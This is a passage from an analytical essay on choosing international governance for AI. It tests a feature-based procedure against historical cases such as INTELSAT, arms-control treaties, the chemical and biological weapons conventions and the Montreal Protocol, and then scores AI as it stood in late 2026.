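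| Encryption, 1990s | Yes, in the government's view | No: cheap, and easy to copy | Companies | No | Defences, and rules for other assets |
| Genetic engineering, 1975 | Feared | Partly: cheap, but laboratories can contain the material | Researchers, many with public grants | Yes | Hybrid |

In three of the rows, the result matches what governments and scientists did. For encryption, the result is to avoid the export controls that the United States tried and then abandoned. American officials had more success with telephone and broadband companies, the asset they could still reach.

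This agreement is weak evidence for the procedure, because the questions came from the same four histories. The procedure is mainly useful for showing people where they disagree. If one official wants a treaty and another does not, they can find the first question on which their answers differ and look for evidence on it.

### What four cases cannot settle

Five yes-or-no features can combine in 2⁵, or 32, ways, and Vermeer's three scenarios cover these combinations very unevenly. The count below takes the features to be broad risk, high cost, controllable assets, government leadership and shared interests.

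| Scenario | Features it fixes | Combinations it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, costly and controllable | 3 | 4 |
| Minimal risk | 1 | 16 |
| Dangerous and cheap | 2 | 8 |
| No scenario: dangerous, costly and not controllable | 3 | 4 |

Half of all the combinations therefore get the same advice, to follow the Internet's model, regardless of how expensive the technology is or who leads it. Four others get no advice, even though they are plausible. One example is a trained AI model that cost a billion dollars to make but that a thief can copy onto a portable drive.

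Four cases are also too few to show how much each feature matters. A complete rule for choosing international governance must give a yes or a no for each of the 32 combinations. The histories settle only four of these, so 2²⁸ different rules, about 268 million, fit the record. Most are absurd, but some sensible ones conflict. "Use a treaty when the technology is costly" fits all four cases if the Internet counts as cheap by the 1990s, and so does "use a treaty when governments lead". Both fit because nuclear technology is the only one of the four that was clearly costly and the only one that governments led throughout. The two rules give opposite answers for a costly technology that companies lead, such as frontier AI.

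Cases that differ in only one feature are the most informative to compare. On the coding above, the Internet and genetic engineering differ only in perceived risk. Engineers set Internet standards among themselves, while a government agency attached safety rules to its grants for biologists. The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty concerned the same weapons, and the largest difference on these five features was that the superpowers shared an interest in restraint by the time of the treaty. These two comparisons support asking the first and fourth questions, although much else also changed between 1946 and 1968.

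The Internet also shows why the procedure should not begin by asking whether governments can control the physical assets. Governments could have controlled the Internet's cables and exchanges, but few people saw a danger that would have justified inspectors. An assessor who started with that question would have put the Internet in the same group as nuclear technology.

### Cheap and dangerous technology

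Vermeer's advice is hardest to follow when a technology is dangerous and cheap to develop. For dangerous AI that people can build on ordinary computers, Vermeer prefers the genetic engineering model to strict controls. Yet in the study's table, such AI resembles encryption, because both are risky, have civilian and military uses, are cheap to develop and lack a controllable physical asset. It shares only two of these four features with genetic engineering, the risk and the low cost.

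The features missing from this scenario helped the biologists' rules to work. Vermeer points out that genetic engineering nearly always involves physical things, such as cell cultures or patients, and that strict laws already govern work with them. Vermeer also writes that genetic engineers broadly agreed that the risks were meaningful, and that no similar consensus exists for AI. The recommended model therefore depends on two conditions that are absent in the scenario for which Vermeer recommends it.

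The best defence of the recommendation is that a precedent can be a warning. If cheap, dangerous AI resembles encryption, then controls like those on encryption will probably fail too, which is a reason to try something else. Genetic engineering is the only other technology of the four that was both cheap and risky. Encryption's history also supports the recommendation, because the National Security Agency's agreement with academics worked for a time without any physical asset to control. Consensus doesn't need to exist at the start either, since the scientists at Asilomar disagreed when they arrived.

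This defence rebuts the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't show that the governance model would be strong enough. Suppose 10,000 groups around the world could build a dangerous model and 99.9 per cent of them respect a professional norm against it. Ten groups would still be free to build one, which is far too many when a single group can cause the harm alone. Professional disapproval also doesn't restrain people outside the profession, as Emery-Xu and colleagues point out.

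How much this objection matters depends on whether the feared harm is accidental or deliberate. The biologists at Asilomar were afraid of infecting themselves and their neighbours by mistake, so they had every reason to follow a good safety rule once they knew it, whereas someone who wants to cause an epidemic does not. Vermeer's recommendation therefore makes sense for accidents with cheap technology and for well-meaning researchers who might publish something dangerous. Against deliberate misuse, governments also need the fallback from the second question, which is to have defences and to control something else that the wrongdoer needs. Vermeer allows for this, noting that governments can probably always find some physical asset that gives them a degree of control.

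### Costly but low in risk: INTELSAT

For low-risk AI, Vermeer advises funding neglected research and leaving standards to private communities, but this advice does not address cost. The same approach worked for the Internet partly because many organisations could afford to take part. A technology that only one or two companies can afford raises a different problem, which governments faced in the 1960s with communications satellites.

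A failed telephone satellite would not have endangered people in other countries. The rockets had military uses, but the satellites would mostly carry calls and television. Applying only the first question in the procedure would therefore have meant leaving them to the market. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes what the market would probably have produced. AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States, was planning its own system. Its satellites would have needed expensive ground stations, and AT&T had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. The US government wanted to reach those countries as part of its rivalry with the Soviet Union. In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to set up a global system with other nations.

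Governments began signing the founding agreement in August 1964. The text, printed in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), put the cost at $200 million. Each member paid a percentage of the cost, called its quota, and received the same percentage of the ownership and the votes.

| Member | Quota | Share of the $200 million |
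|---|---|---|
| United States, through Comsat | 61% | $122 million |
| United Kingdom | 8.4% | $16.8 million |
| France | 6.1% | $12.2 million |
| West Germany | 6.1% | $12.2 million |
| Canada | 3.75% | $7.5 million |
| Australia | 2.75% | $5.5 million |
| Japan | 2% | $4 million |
| Twelve others, including Vatican City | 9.9% | $19.8 million |

Comsat managed the system under a committee of the members. If the committee could not agree unanimously, a simple majority decided ordinary matters, which the United States had by itself. But 14 kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the main budgets and large contracts, needed the largest member's votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points from others. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so the Americans needed some European support. For certain urgent decisions, such as launches, the extra requirement fell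 to 8.5 points after 60 days. Those three countries could supply exactly that, so the Europeans could delay the first satellites but not stop them.

New members could hold at most 17 per cent between them, and existing members' quotas shrank in proportion as they joined. The American share started at 61 per cent, so it could not fall below 0.83 × 61, or about 50.6 per cent. Forethought gives the initial share as 60.1 per cent, but that must be a slip, since 83 per cent of 60.1 is just under half and would not have guaranteed the majority that MacAskill and Hadshar describe.

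The first satellite went up in April 1965, and by 1969 the system covered every inhabited continent. The members had agreed to negotiate permanent terms later, when the other countries expected to be in a stronger position. The permanent agreement capped the American vote at 40 per cent and moved management from Comsat to INTELSAT by 1979. According to the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), it took effect in February 1973, after approval by two-thirds of the members, who together had to hold two-thirds of the quotas. The United States still held more than half of the quotas, so it could have blocked the change, but it accepted it.

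The reasons for a shared monopoly later weakened. Hecker (2005), in *Market Developments in the Global Satellite Services Industry*, told Congress that governments had protected INTELSAT from competition because a global system was risky and expensive to build. By the 1980s equipment was cheaper and demand was higher. President Reagan decided in 1984 that competition was in the national interest, and PanAmSat began launching rival satellites in 1988. Fibre-optic cables also took much of the telephone traffic. Competitors complained that INTELSAT often paid no tax and was immune from lawsuits. National telephone companies part-owned INTELSAT and in many countries were also the regulators, and competitors suspected them of favouring it. INTELSAT's own managers found decisions among governments too slow.

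In July 2001 INTELSAT transferred nearly all its assets to a private company in Bermuda, and its members received shares in proportion to their investment. GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, shows that the former members' telecommunications companies owned 86.1 per cent on the day of the transfer, with Comsat the largest at 21.8 per cent. Four private investors bought the company in January 2005. A small treaty organisation, ITSO, still oversees the company's public-service duties. ITSO's *Chairman Document Combining all TORS* (2026) lists, among the matters under review, how to ensure that the company pays the minimum ITSO needs.

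INTELSAT shows a gap in the reconstructed procedure. The first question covers only harm, but governments may also want international rules in order to provide a service. An assessor who finds little risk should therefore ask whether private suppliers would leave out people whom governments want to serve, and whether serving them requires help from other countries. Both were true for satellites. Other countries had to allow ground stations on their territory and agree to reserve radio frequencies.

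High cost makes restraint on a dangerous technology easier to enforce because it keeps the number of actors small. When the technology is safe, high cost instead tends to leave a single supplier in control and gives countries a reason to share the expense. Falling costs weaken an agreement on restraint, but they help a shared service because private companies can take it over. The founders of a joint enterprise like INTELSAT should therefore set a date for reviewing whether it is still necessary.

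### An INTELSAT for AI

MacAskill and Hadshar studied INTELSAT as a possible model for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. They argue that AGI, like satellites, will probably have mainly commercial uses, which makes INTELSAT a closer match in this respect than the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, to which other writers had compared a joint AGI project. They see INTELSAT as proof that countries can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic importance, and that a leading power may gain by sharing one it could build alone. They also admire its speed, since governments signed the first agreement only two years after Congress created Comsat. They do not claim that an international project is desirable, or that INTELSAT is clearly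 the best model for one.

MacAskill went further in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work in progress that includes a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more AI companies to do the work, and members would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project.

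| | INTELSAT, 1964 | Proposed AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 61% | 52% |
| Ordinary decisions | Simple majority | Simple majority |
| Major decisions | The largest member plus 12.5 points, or sometimes 8.5 | Two-thirds of votes, and two-thirds of the founders |
| Permanent terms | Planned for 1970, in force in 1973 | Within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if sooner |

The United States would make most decisions alone, but other countries would have real influence over a few important ones, including when to release a model and which values to train into it. Forethought presents this division as the central idea because it gives other countries that influence without slowing down everything else. To stop the United States from taking over, MacAskill would put half the computing power in other founding countries, give all the founders' leaders access to switches that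 can shut down the data centres, and split the encrypted model weights among the founders.

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, but the voting rules could let it reach a two-thirds majority alone. The other founders would together hold 15 per cent, and countries that keep to the rules would receive another 10 per cent. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would have no votes. If companies bought all of it and the treaty counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of every 77 voting shares, or 67.5 per cent. The only check would then be the additional requirement for two-thirds of the founders to agree. MacAskill's summary of the proposal includes that requirement, but the draft treaty's section on voting leaves it out.

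MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge several differences between satellites and AGI. AGI is likely to have much greater military value, so the United States may be less willing to share it, and MacAskill and Hadshar suggest limiting full technical access to a few close allies. Governments paid for much of the early satellite technology and owned all the rockets, whereas private companies lead AI and own nearly all the chips. The United States also depends on other countries for advanced chips and the machines that make them. This dependence gives allies more bargaining power than Europe had in 1964, and could make an agreement fairer but slower to negotiate.

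MacAskill also worries that the project, like any of its kind, could become bureaucratic and fall behind competitors, or put too much power in a few hands. MacAskill calls the small group of founders unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. MacAskill presumes that the United States would refuse to accept China as a founder, though China could join later. If China stayed out, a race or a conflict could result.

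The biggest difficulty is that INTELSAT was a model for sharing a safe technology, while MacAskill wants the AGI project largely to manage a dangerous one. Nobody had to search for secret communications satellites, because a rival system threatened little except INTELSAT's revenue. The AGI project would have to verify that countries were not training forbidden models, as nuclear inspectors verify compliance, and would face all the problems of counting chips. MacAskill would reward countries that comply with profits and access to the models, and exclude others from trade in AI. These incentives might persuade a small country, but they would do less to persuade China, which can build its own models. The European governments of 1964, by contrast, considered a rival satellite system and found that they lacked the technology.

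Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss a similar arrangement, which they call an International Monopoly. In their view, it would need less intrusive monitoring than a treaty that restricts every country's AI programme, because an unassailable lead might discourage others from trying to catch up. Countries might lose some sovereignty, however, and the lead would have to last. INTELSAT kept its near-monopoly for little more than a decade after achieving global coverage, and customers benefited when it ended. MacAskill wants a monopoly on AGI partly so that its developers can slow down at dangerous moments, and they would lose that freedom once a competitor caught up.

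## Checking the method against the historical record

INTELSAT was the first case outside Vermeer's four used to test the procedure, and following the procedure would have led to the wrong governance model. A fair test needs more cases, preferably ones collected without this procedure in mind.

*Dual Use Deception* (Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, *International Organization*, 2023) contains the most systematic collection of historical cases. It lists every technology that, by the paper's definition, states have used as a weapon or to carry weapons since the industrial revolution. The list has 24 technologies, from machine guns to satellites, but a few changed so much that they count more than once, which makes 29 episodes. For each episode, Vaynman and Volpe examined whether states tried to limit the military use by agreement, and what got in the way.

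Vermeer's table has a yes-or-no column for dual use. Vaynman and Volpe point out that nearly every weapon has a civilian relative, so a plain "yes" explains little. They replace it with two features:

- **Distinguishability** is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship carries, but many military drones look the same as civilian ones. The rating also depends on how people develop and deploy the technology, and on how quickly they could convert a civilian version.
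- **Integration** is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Long-range rockets do very few jobs, while ships do a great many.

Each feature causes a different problem. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to see a lot before they can rule out cheating. If the technology is everywhere, inspectors who see a lot will also learn things that have nothing to do with the agreement, such as where an army is weak or how a company makes its products. Vaynman and Volpe argue this in words, but a line of algebra sums it up. Let n be the least access that inspectors need and m the most that a government will allow. An inspected agreement is possible only if

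n ≤ m

Low distinguishability raises n, and high integration lowers m. This gives four predictions.

| Features | Prediction | Episodes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart, few uses | Best prospects, with little need for inspectors | 2 | Agreements on both: long-range missiles from 1970, and space weapons before 1970 |
| Easy to tell apart, many uses | Agreements possible, with restricted inspections or none | 16 | Agreements on 13; victors imposed controls on defeated countries in the other 3 |
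| Hard to tell apart, few uses | Agreements possible, if narrow or closely inspected | 6 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons; none on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles |
| Hard to tell apart, many uses | Worst prospects | 5 | None on cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles or space weapons since 1970; a ban on biological weapons without verification |

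In the group of 16, states often managed without inspectors. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships and aircraft carriers, and governments relied on their own intelligence services to watch foreign shipyards. Where states did allow inspections, they restricted them. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited when and where inspectors could look.

### Missiles and anti-satellite weapons

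In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites had already found the main Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and sites for space missions as for missiles. The Americans therefore asked to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed.

By the early 1970s the two kinds of rocket no longer looked alike. Space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites with a lot of equipment, while the armed forces had moved their missiles into hardened underground silos. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits in 1972 and 1979. Other scholars attribute this change to better spy satellites, but Vaynman and Volpe reply that American intelligence analysts, in a 1971 estimate, attributed it to visible differences between the rockets.

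Space technology developed in the opposite direction. In the 1960s satellites did few jobs, and American officials were confident that they would recognise a Soviet bomb in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned such bombs but included no way to verify the ban. In the 1970s engineers built spacecraft that could steer close to other spacecraft and dock with them, an ability that can be used to repair a satellite or to wreck it. Armies, shipping companies and surveyors were also starting to depend on satellites.

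Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. The Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might disclose information at "an unacceptable risk".

The superpowers signed their second agreement on long-range missiles in June 1979, during the first round of the anti-satellite talks, and a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987, the year the last round began. The same mutually suspicious governments agreed on missiles but not on anti-satellite weapons, so hostility between them can't fully explain why the talks on those weapons failed.

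A rough count of the episodes also supports the theory, more strongly for how easy military use is to recognise than for how many uses a technology has. Excluding the three cases in which victors imposed the controls, states reached some agreement in all 15 episodes where military use was easy to recognise, but in only 4 of the 11 where it was not. If ease of recognition made no difference, a split this uneven would turn up about once in 2,000 random shuffles. Among those 11 cases, states reached agreement in 3 of the 6 with few uses and 1 of the 5 with many. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in three.

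Even that gap depends on a single judgement. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical weapons and modern biological weapons identical ratings: hard to tell from civilian technology, isolated within the armed forces, and closely tied to a widespread civilian industry. But they place chemical weapons in the group with few uses and biological weapons in the group with many, because they conclude from the negotiations that commercial secrecy mattered more in the biological case. If both belonged in the group with many uses, the score would be 2 of 5 against 2 of 6, almost no difference. Their reasons are sensible, but they took them from the same negotiations that the rating is supposed to predict.

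Vaynman and Volpe also compare the kinds of agreement states made, and they do not rely on counts like these. They say that power, domestic politics and mutual interest affect the result as well as technology. They examine only what difference technology makes when those other factors are equal. The evidence on integration therefore has to come from the case histories.

### Why states accepted nuclear inspectors

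Enriching uranium for a power station looks much like enriching it for a bomb, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty needed inspectors inside the plants. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states could accept inspectors because nuclear technology is isolated from other activities. An inspector in an enrichment plant learns almost nothing about a country's tanks, aircraft or other factories. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use the inspectors for industrial espionage, but only in nuclear technology. They also saw an advantage in showing the Soviet government, through inspections, that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

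Inspecting a widespread technology was much harder. After the First World War, the Allies tried to stop Germany from making weapons, but it had 7,000 factories, many of which could make civilian or military goods. One firm, Rhein-Metall, produced artillery while claiming to develop railway equipment, and inspectors had to keep coming back unannounced. Germany put up with this because it had lost the war. Nobody can impose such inspections on the United States or China.

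Both features seem to make AI difficult to control, because one model can serve civilian and military users, and both are building AI into many other systems. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect efforts to limit military AI by treaty to fail even if governments agree on the danger. They suggest rules about behaviour instead, because other countries can see the effects of an action without entering a laboratory. They acknowledge that others could then respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack on a bank, but not for an epidemic.

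Vaynman and Volpe's test does not cover AI chips, because it excludes components that cannot be weapons by themselves, such as microprocessors. Their appendix quickly rates semiconductors and high-performance computers and places both in the group with the worst prospects. But they do not count the lack of a treaty on either as support for their theory. Governments had little to gain from limiting these technologies and never seriously considered it, so the absence of a treaty does not show whether inspection would have worked.

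A rule about chips might also avoid the need to separate military from civilian use. The 1987 treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whatever warhead they carried. Governments could similarly limit all training runs above a certain size, whatever the model is for. Inspectors would measure the size of the run, which is easier than working out its purpose. They would still need information from data centres that also do secret work.

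### When better monitoring exposes more

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines that remaining half. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, imagines a modest agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a set size in advance and let monitors check. The monitors would want to know how many chips there are, how they are connected and how busy they are. They could use the same information to work out how an AI company organises its training, where a country's computing bottlenecks lie, and how fast it could mobilise its chips in a crisis.

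Daley accepts that satellites and remote sensors can let monitors verify more while intruding less, but argues that the AI that spots a forbidden run can also extract secrets from data that seemed harmless. A government has to consider what a rival might infer from stored data with the tools of ten years later. In the algebra above, better analysis lowers both n, the access that monitors need, and m, the access that a government will risk. If m falls further than n, better analysis makes agreement less likely.

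These effects can reinforce each other. A government that fears spying hands over less data, which leaves more doubt about cheating. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Daley compares this with the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The numbers were based on how much uncertainty each government was willing to accept, not on seismology. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required inspectors.

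Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that a monitoring system should separate the answer to the compliance question from any other information it picks up. The inspected country should also be able to check what the monitors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work for a whole agreement against a hostile state.

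The argument is plausible, but Daley offers no case in which better monitoring prevented an agreement. Spy satellites improved during the 1960s, and they at least did not prevent the missile agreements that followed. Daley still considers large training runs worth monitoring, because they leave evidence before the model is finished. Detection would come too late if it happened only after someone had trained and copied the model.

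### Chemical weapons: cheap to make, but inspected

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention faced the same conflict between checking and secrecy, and largely resolved it. The convention, in force since 1997, bans the production, storage and use of chemical weapons. A member can ask for a surprise inspection of any site in another member country, but the host may limit what inspectors see, for instance by locking data in a safe or covering sensitive equipment. Chemical companies helped write these procedures. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the companies were used to government inspectors at home, and their industry was mature enough that it had relatively few secrets to lose.

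The procedure does not predict this treaty. Chemical weapons can kill many strangers in other countries, so they need international rules. But the procedure recommends inspection only for technologies with few capable actors and an asset that outsiders can find, count and withhold. *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, compared the costs of the three kinds of weapon.

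| Weapon | Approximate cost in 1993 | Treaty with routine inspections? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | $200 million to make one bomb a year openly; 10 to 50 times as much for a larger secret programme | Yes |
| Chemical | Tens of millions of dollars for hundreds of tons | Yes |
| Biological | Possibly under $10 million for a large arsenal | No |

Chemical weapons are much cheaper than nuclear ones, yet both are subject to inspection. The Office of Technology Assessment also found that chemists and most of the equipment were widely available, and that civilian chemical plants were hundreds of times more numerous than nuclear facilities. Some pesticide plants could be converted to make nerve agents within weeks or months. The procedure would have recommended at most a hybrid based on this evidence, and perhaps only defences.

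Governments chose an inspected treaty anyway, and it achieved a great deal. WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025) reproduces a paper by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, and adds recent figures. The convention's 193 members declared 97 production sites, and have since destroyed 74 and converted the other 23 to peaceful work. They also declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons. In July 2023, the OPCW confirmed the destruction of the last of these weapons, a sarin-filled rocket at a plant in Kentucky.

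The procedure went wrong because it takes account of how cheap a weapon is but not how much of it an attacker needs. An army needs hundreds of tonnes of a chemical agent, along with depots and trained units, which inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding. An assassin needs very little. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports that Britain sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories in July. Britain accuses them of helping to develop the nerve agent used against a former Russian spy in England in 2018 and a chemical believed to have killed the opposition activist Alexei Navalny in 2024. Twenty years of inspections had not prevented either attack.

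Routine inspection is also more limited than the term implies. Companies report on their chemicals to their own government, which passes the information to the OPCW, as the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* explains. The American Chemical Society reports more than 5,000 declared industrial sites in 2014, and Diplomat Magazine's *The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) today* (2015) reports that inspectors had by then completed 3,000 industry inspections. That is about 160 a year since 1997, so the average site would be inspected roughly once every 30 years, although inspectors visit the most sensitive sites more often.

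Inspectors can also miss what a government does not declare. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the OPCW later found significant gaps in its declaration. In April 2026, the OPCW (2026) was still reporting on a visit to a site with undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons.

The procedure's question about shared interests gives a better result. Armed forces used chemical weapons for only a narrow range of tasks, and Vaynman and Volpe find that these forces saw benefits in inspections and few risks. A government that cheated would have gained little. So a treaty with inspections can cover even a cheap weapon, provided that only a large quantity is dangerous and governments have little to gain by cheating. An AI model that someone can copy onto a portable drive clearly fails the condition about quantity.

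### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has 189 members but no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). The procedure is right about enforcement in this case. Dangerous microbes occur in nature and multiply, so inspectors can't usefully count them and no supplier can withhold them. Daley notes that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Governments using the procedure would have had reason not to rely on a ban, and the secret Soviet programme shows that they would have been right.

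The method is less good at explaining why governments signed a ban at all. Vaynman and Volpe's explanation is that the United States had already decided to end its own programme, saw little military value in the weapons, and assumed that the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat. Negotiators left out verification because the Soviet Union would not have accepted inspectors on its territory. Governments can therefore agree to a treaty that nobody can enforce if each believes it is giving up little. However, the American assumption about the Soviet Union was wrong.

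Vaynman and Volpe think that having no treaty might have been better than having the Biological Weapons Convention, given its serious compliance problems. That may be too harsh, because the convention requires each member to stop people on its territory from making biological weapons, which is useful even if some governments break their promises. But the ban's value depends on governments not assuming that it protects them.

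The growth of biotechnology hindered later attempts to add inspections. Vaynman and Volpe report that companies strongly opposed inspectors who might see their research, and the negotiations collapsed in the early 2000s. In the latest attempt, a working group has spent four years on seven subjects, including compliance and verification, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). After its August session it had five negotiating days left to finish its report for a conference in 2027. Delegates had made progress on a body to review new science, but remained divided over controls on transferring biological materials and technology.

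### The ozone layer: a treaty checked from the air

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a useful further test because it concerns a civilian product, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and in 1990 they decided to phase them out.

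Read literally, the procedure's test for breadth of risk does not cover cases like ozone depletion. It recommends international rules when harm could cross borders and one country's lapse would be enough to cause it. But one small country's CFCs would not have ruined the ozone layer, because the damage depended on all countries' combined emissions. A better test would also recommend international rules when harm crosses borders and countries acting separately would do too little to prevent it.

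After this correction, the other answers fit fairly well. A limited number of companies made CFCs in large plants, so governments could find the producers and count what they made. The American company DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. Companies led the industry, so governments had to pass laws to bind them.

The parties' interests were also unusually favourable. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that complying would cost the United States about $21 billion, and that the benefits, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, would be worth well over $1 trillion even if no other country took part. The United States therefore had no reason to cheat. Poorer countries had less to gain, so the protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, and richer members later set up a fund to pay for it. Members also agreed to stop trading in CFCs with countries that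 stayed out.

The change was so cheap partly because chemical companies could develop substitutes, which DuPont expected to sell. The procedure leaves out this factor. Substitutes make it harder for governments to withhold a weapon's ingredients, because an attacker can switch to them, but a safe substitute makes it easier for people to give up a harmful product they use for innocent reasons. An assessor should therefore ask what ordinary users would do without the product.

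The protocol also works without an international inspectorate. Governments report their own production, and scientists measure how much of each gas is in the air. In 2018 American scientists announced that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. Other researchers traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Air sampling revealed the cheating without exposing any company's secrets, though detection took about six years. No similar measurement could reveal a secret copy of an AI model.

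### Objections to reasoning from cases

The procedure has now been tested on four cases that were not used to build it, including INTELSAT, and it was not fully right on any of them. Each failure suggests a question to add, such as what quantity is needed to cause harm or whether substitutes exist. Adding these questions would make the procedure fit all eight cases so far, but any list of past cases can be fitted by adding enough questions. The revised procedure would still be untested on new cases.

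The shortage of cases affects the whole field. Hatz reports that researchers who compare AI with nuclear weapons raise this problem themselves. Zaidi and Dafoe warn about drawing conclusions from a single example, and Ord notes that history does not show what would have happened otherwise. Vaynman and Volpe study far more cases, but only five are in the group AI would belong to.

Fame also biases the choice of cases, because successful treaties are better known than technologies that nobody tried to govern. Suppose 50 technologies depended on a controllable asset and governments made treaties on 5 of them. Someone who studied only the treaties would find a controllable asset every time and might conclude that such assets lead to treaties, even though 45 of the 50 technologies had no treaty. Vaynman and Volpe reduce this bias by starting from lists of technologies, including those on which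 negotiations failed, and checking for omissions against the texts of arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010. Vermeer's four cases came from the policy debate and have no such safeguard.

Finally, governance partly creates some of the features. Missiles became easy to recognise because governments put them in silos. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that an uninspected nuclear facility in a member state of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would probably be evidence of an illegal weapons programme. That is true only because the treaty requires members to open their peaceful facilities to inspectors, which makes military use easier to detect. Anyone who rates a technology after its rules have taken effect will therefore find a better match between features and governance than existed when people chose the rules. Rating it as it stood before the rules, as Vermeer tries to do for the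 Internet, partly corrects this.

This is also an opportunity for somebody choosing a governance model, because governments can change a technology's features. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, applies distinguishability to AI models and argues that it varies over a model's development and use. Data, algorithms and computing power all serve both civilian and military purposes, though computing power offers the best chance of telling the two apart. After training, distinguishability depends more on which systems people build around the model, how much work it takes to convert them, and whom the developer allows to use the model. Hickey works at OpenAI, which sets such policies for its own models. Governments could go further and keep military AI in separate data centres, much as the superpowers separated missiles from space rockets. Inspectors could then enter civilian centres with less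 risk to military secrets, but the separation would be expensive, and a rival would need a way to confirm it.

None of these objections refutes Hatz's point that an analogy can be useful even when the technologies differ. For example, in one of the 43 works, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) adapt the logic of nuclear deterrence in a proposal called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". They suggest that a country might not try to dominate the world with AI if its rivals could sabotage its data centres in response. A reader who doubts the plan can still use the comparison to identify exactly where it fails. For instance, destroying a data centre does not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere.

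Differences can also be informative. For example, the difficulty of inspecting software led researchers to look at chips. Baker (2023), whose work Hatz reviews, uses the nuclear record and is more hopeful than Vaynman and Volpe. He argues that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods early.

These uses of history do not justify choosing an institution by matching features, because copying a policy still requires close similarity. The features are therefore more reliable for identifying why a governance model might fail than for showing that it will succeed. The biological weapons ban gives good reason to doubt a treaty without inspectors, but the success of the chemical weapons ban does not show that inspectors would work for AI. Comparisons also go out of date. Hatz notes that early studies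 mostly compared AI with the invention of the atomic bomb in the 1940s, while recent ones look to later treaties and safety regulation. He warns that the most relevant analogy may change faster than researchers can study it.

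## Working through the choice for AI in late 2026

The procedure gives no useful answer for AI as a whole, because a company training the world's best model, a student downloading an older one and a dentist using AI to answer the telephone differ on nearly every feature. The table therefore scores these three cases separately, as they stood in December 2026. Each entry ends with a confidence rating, where high means about a 90 per cent chance that the entry is right and medium means about 70 per cent. These percentages are judgements, and another assessor could reasonably choose different ones.

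| Feature | Training frontier models | Open-weight models already released | Business and consumer applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of risk | Broad, because the newest models can break into a hardened test network, and a stolen copy works anywhere. *High* | Broad, because users can remove the safeguards, though these models trail the best by months. *Medium* | Mostly narrow, because customers bear most of the losses and can sue. *Medium* |
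| Cost of entry | High, because a leading developer spends tens of billions of dollars a year on computing. *High* | Low, because the download is free and anyone can rent a server. *High* | Low, because a small firm can build on another company's model. *High* |
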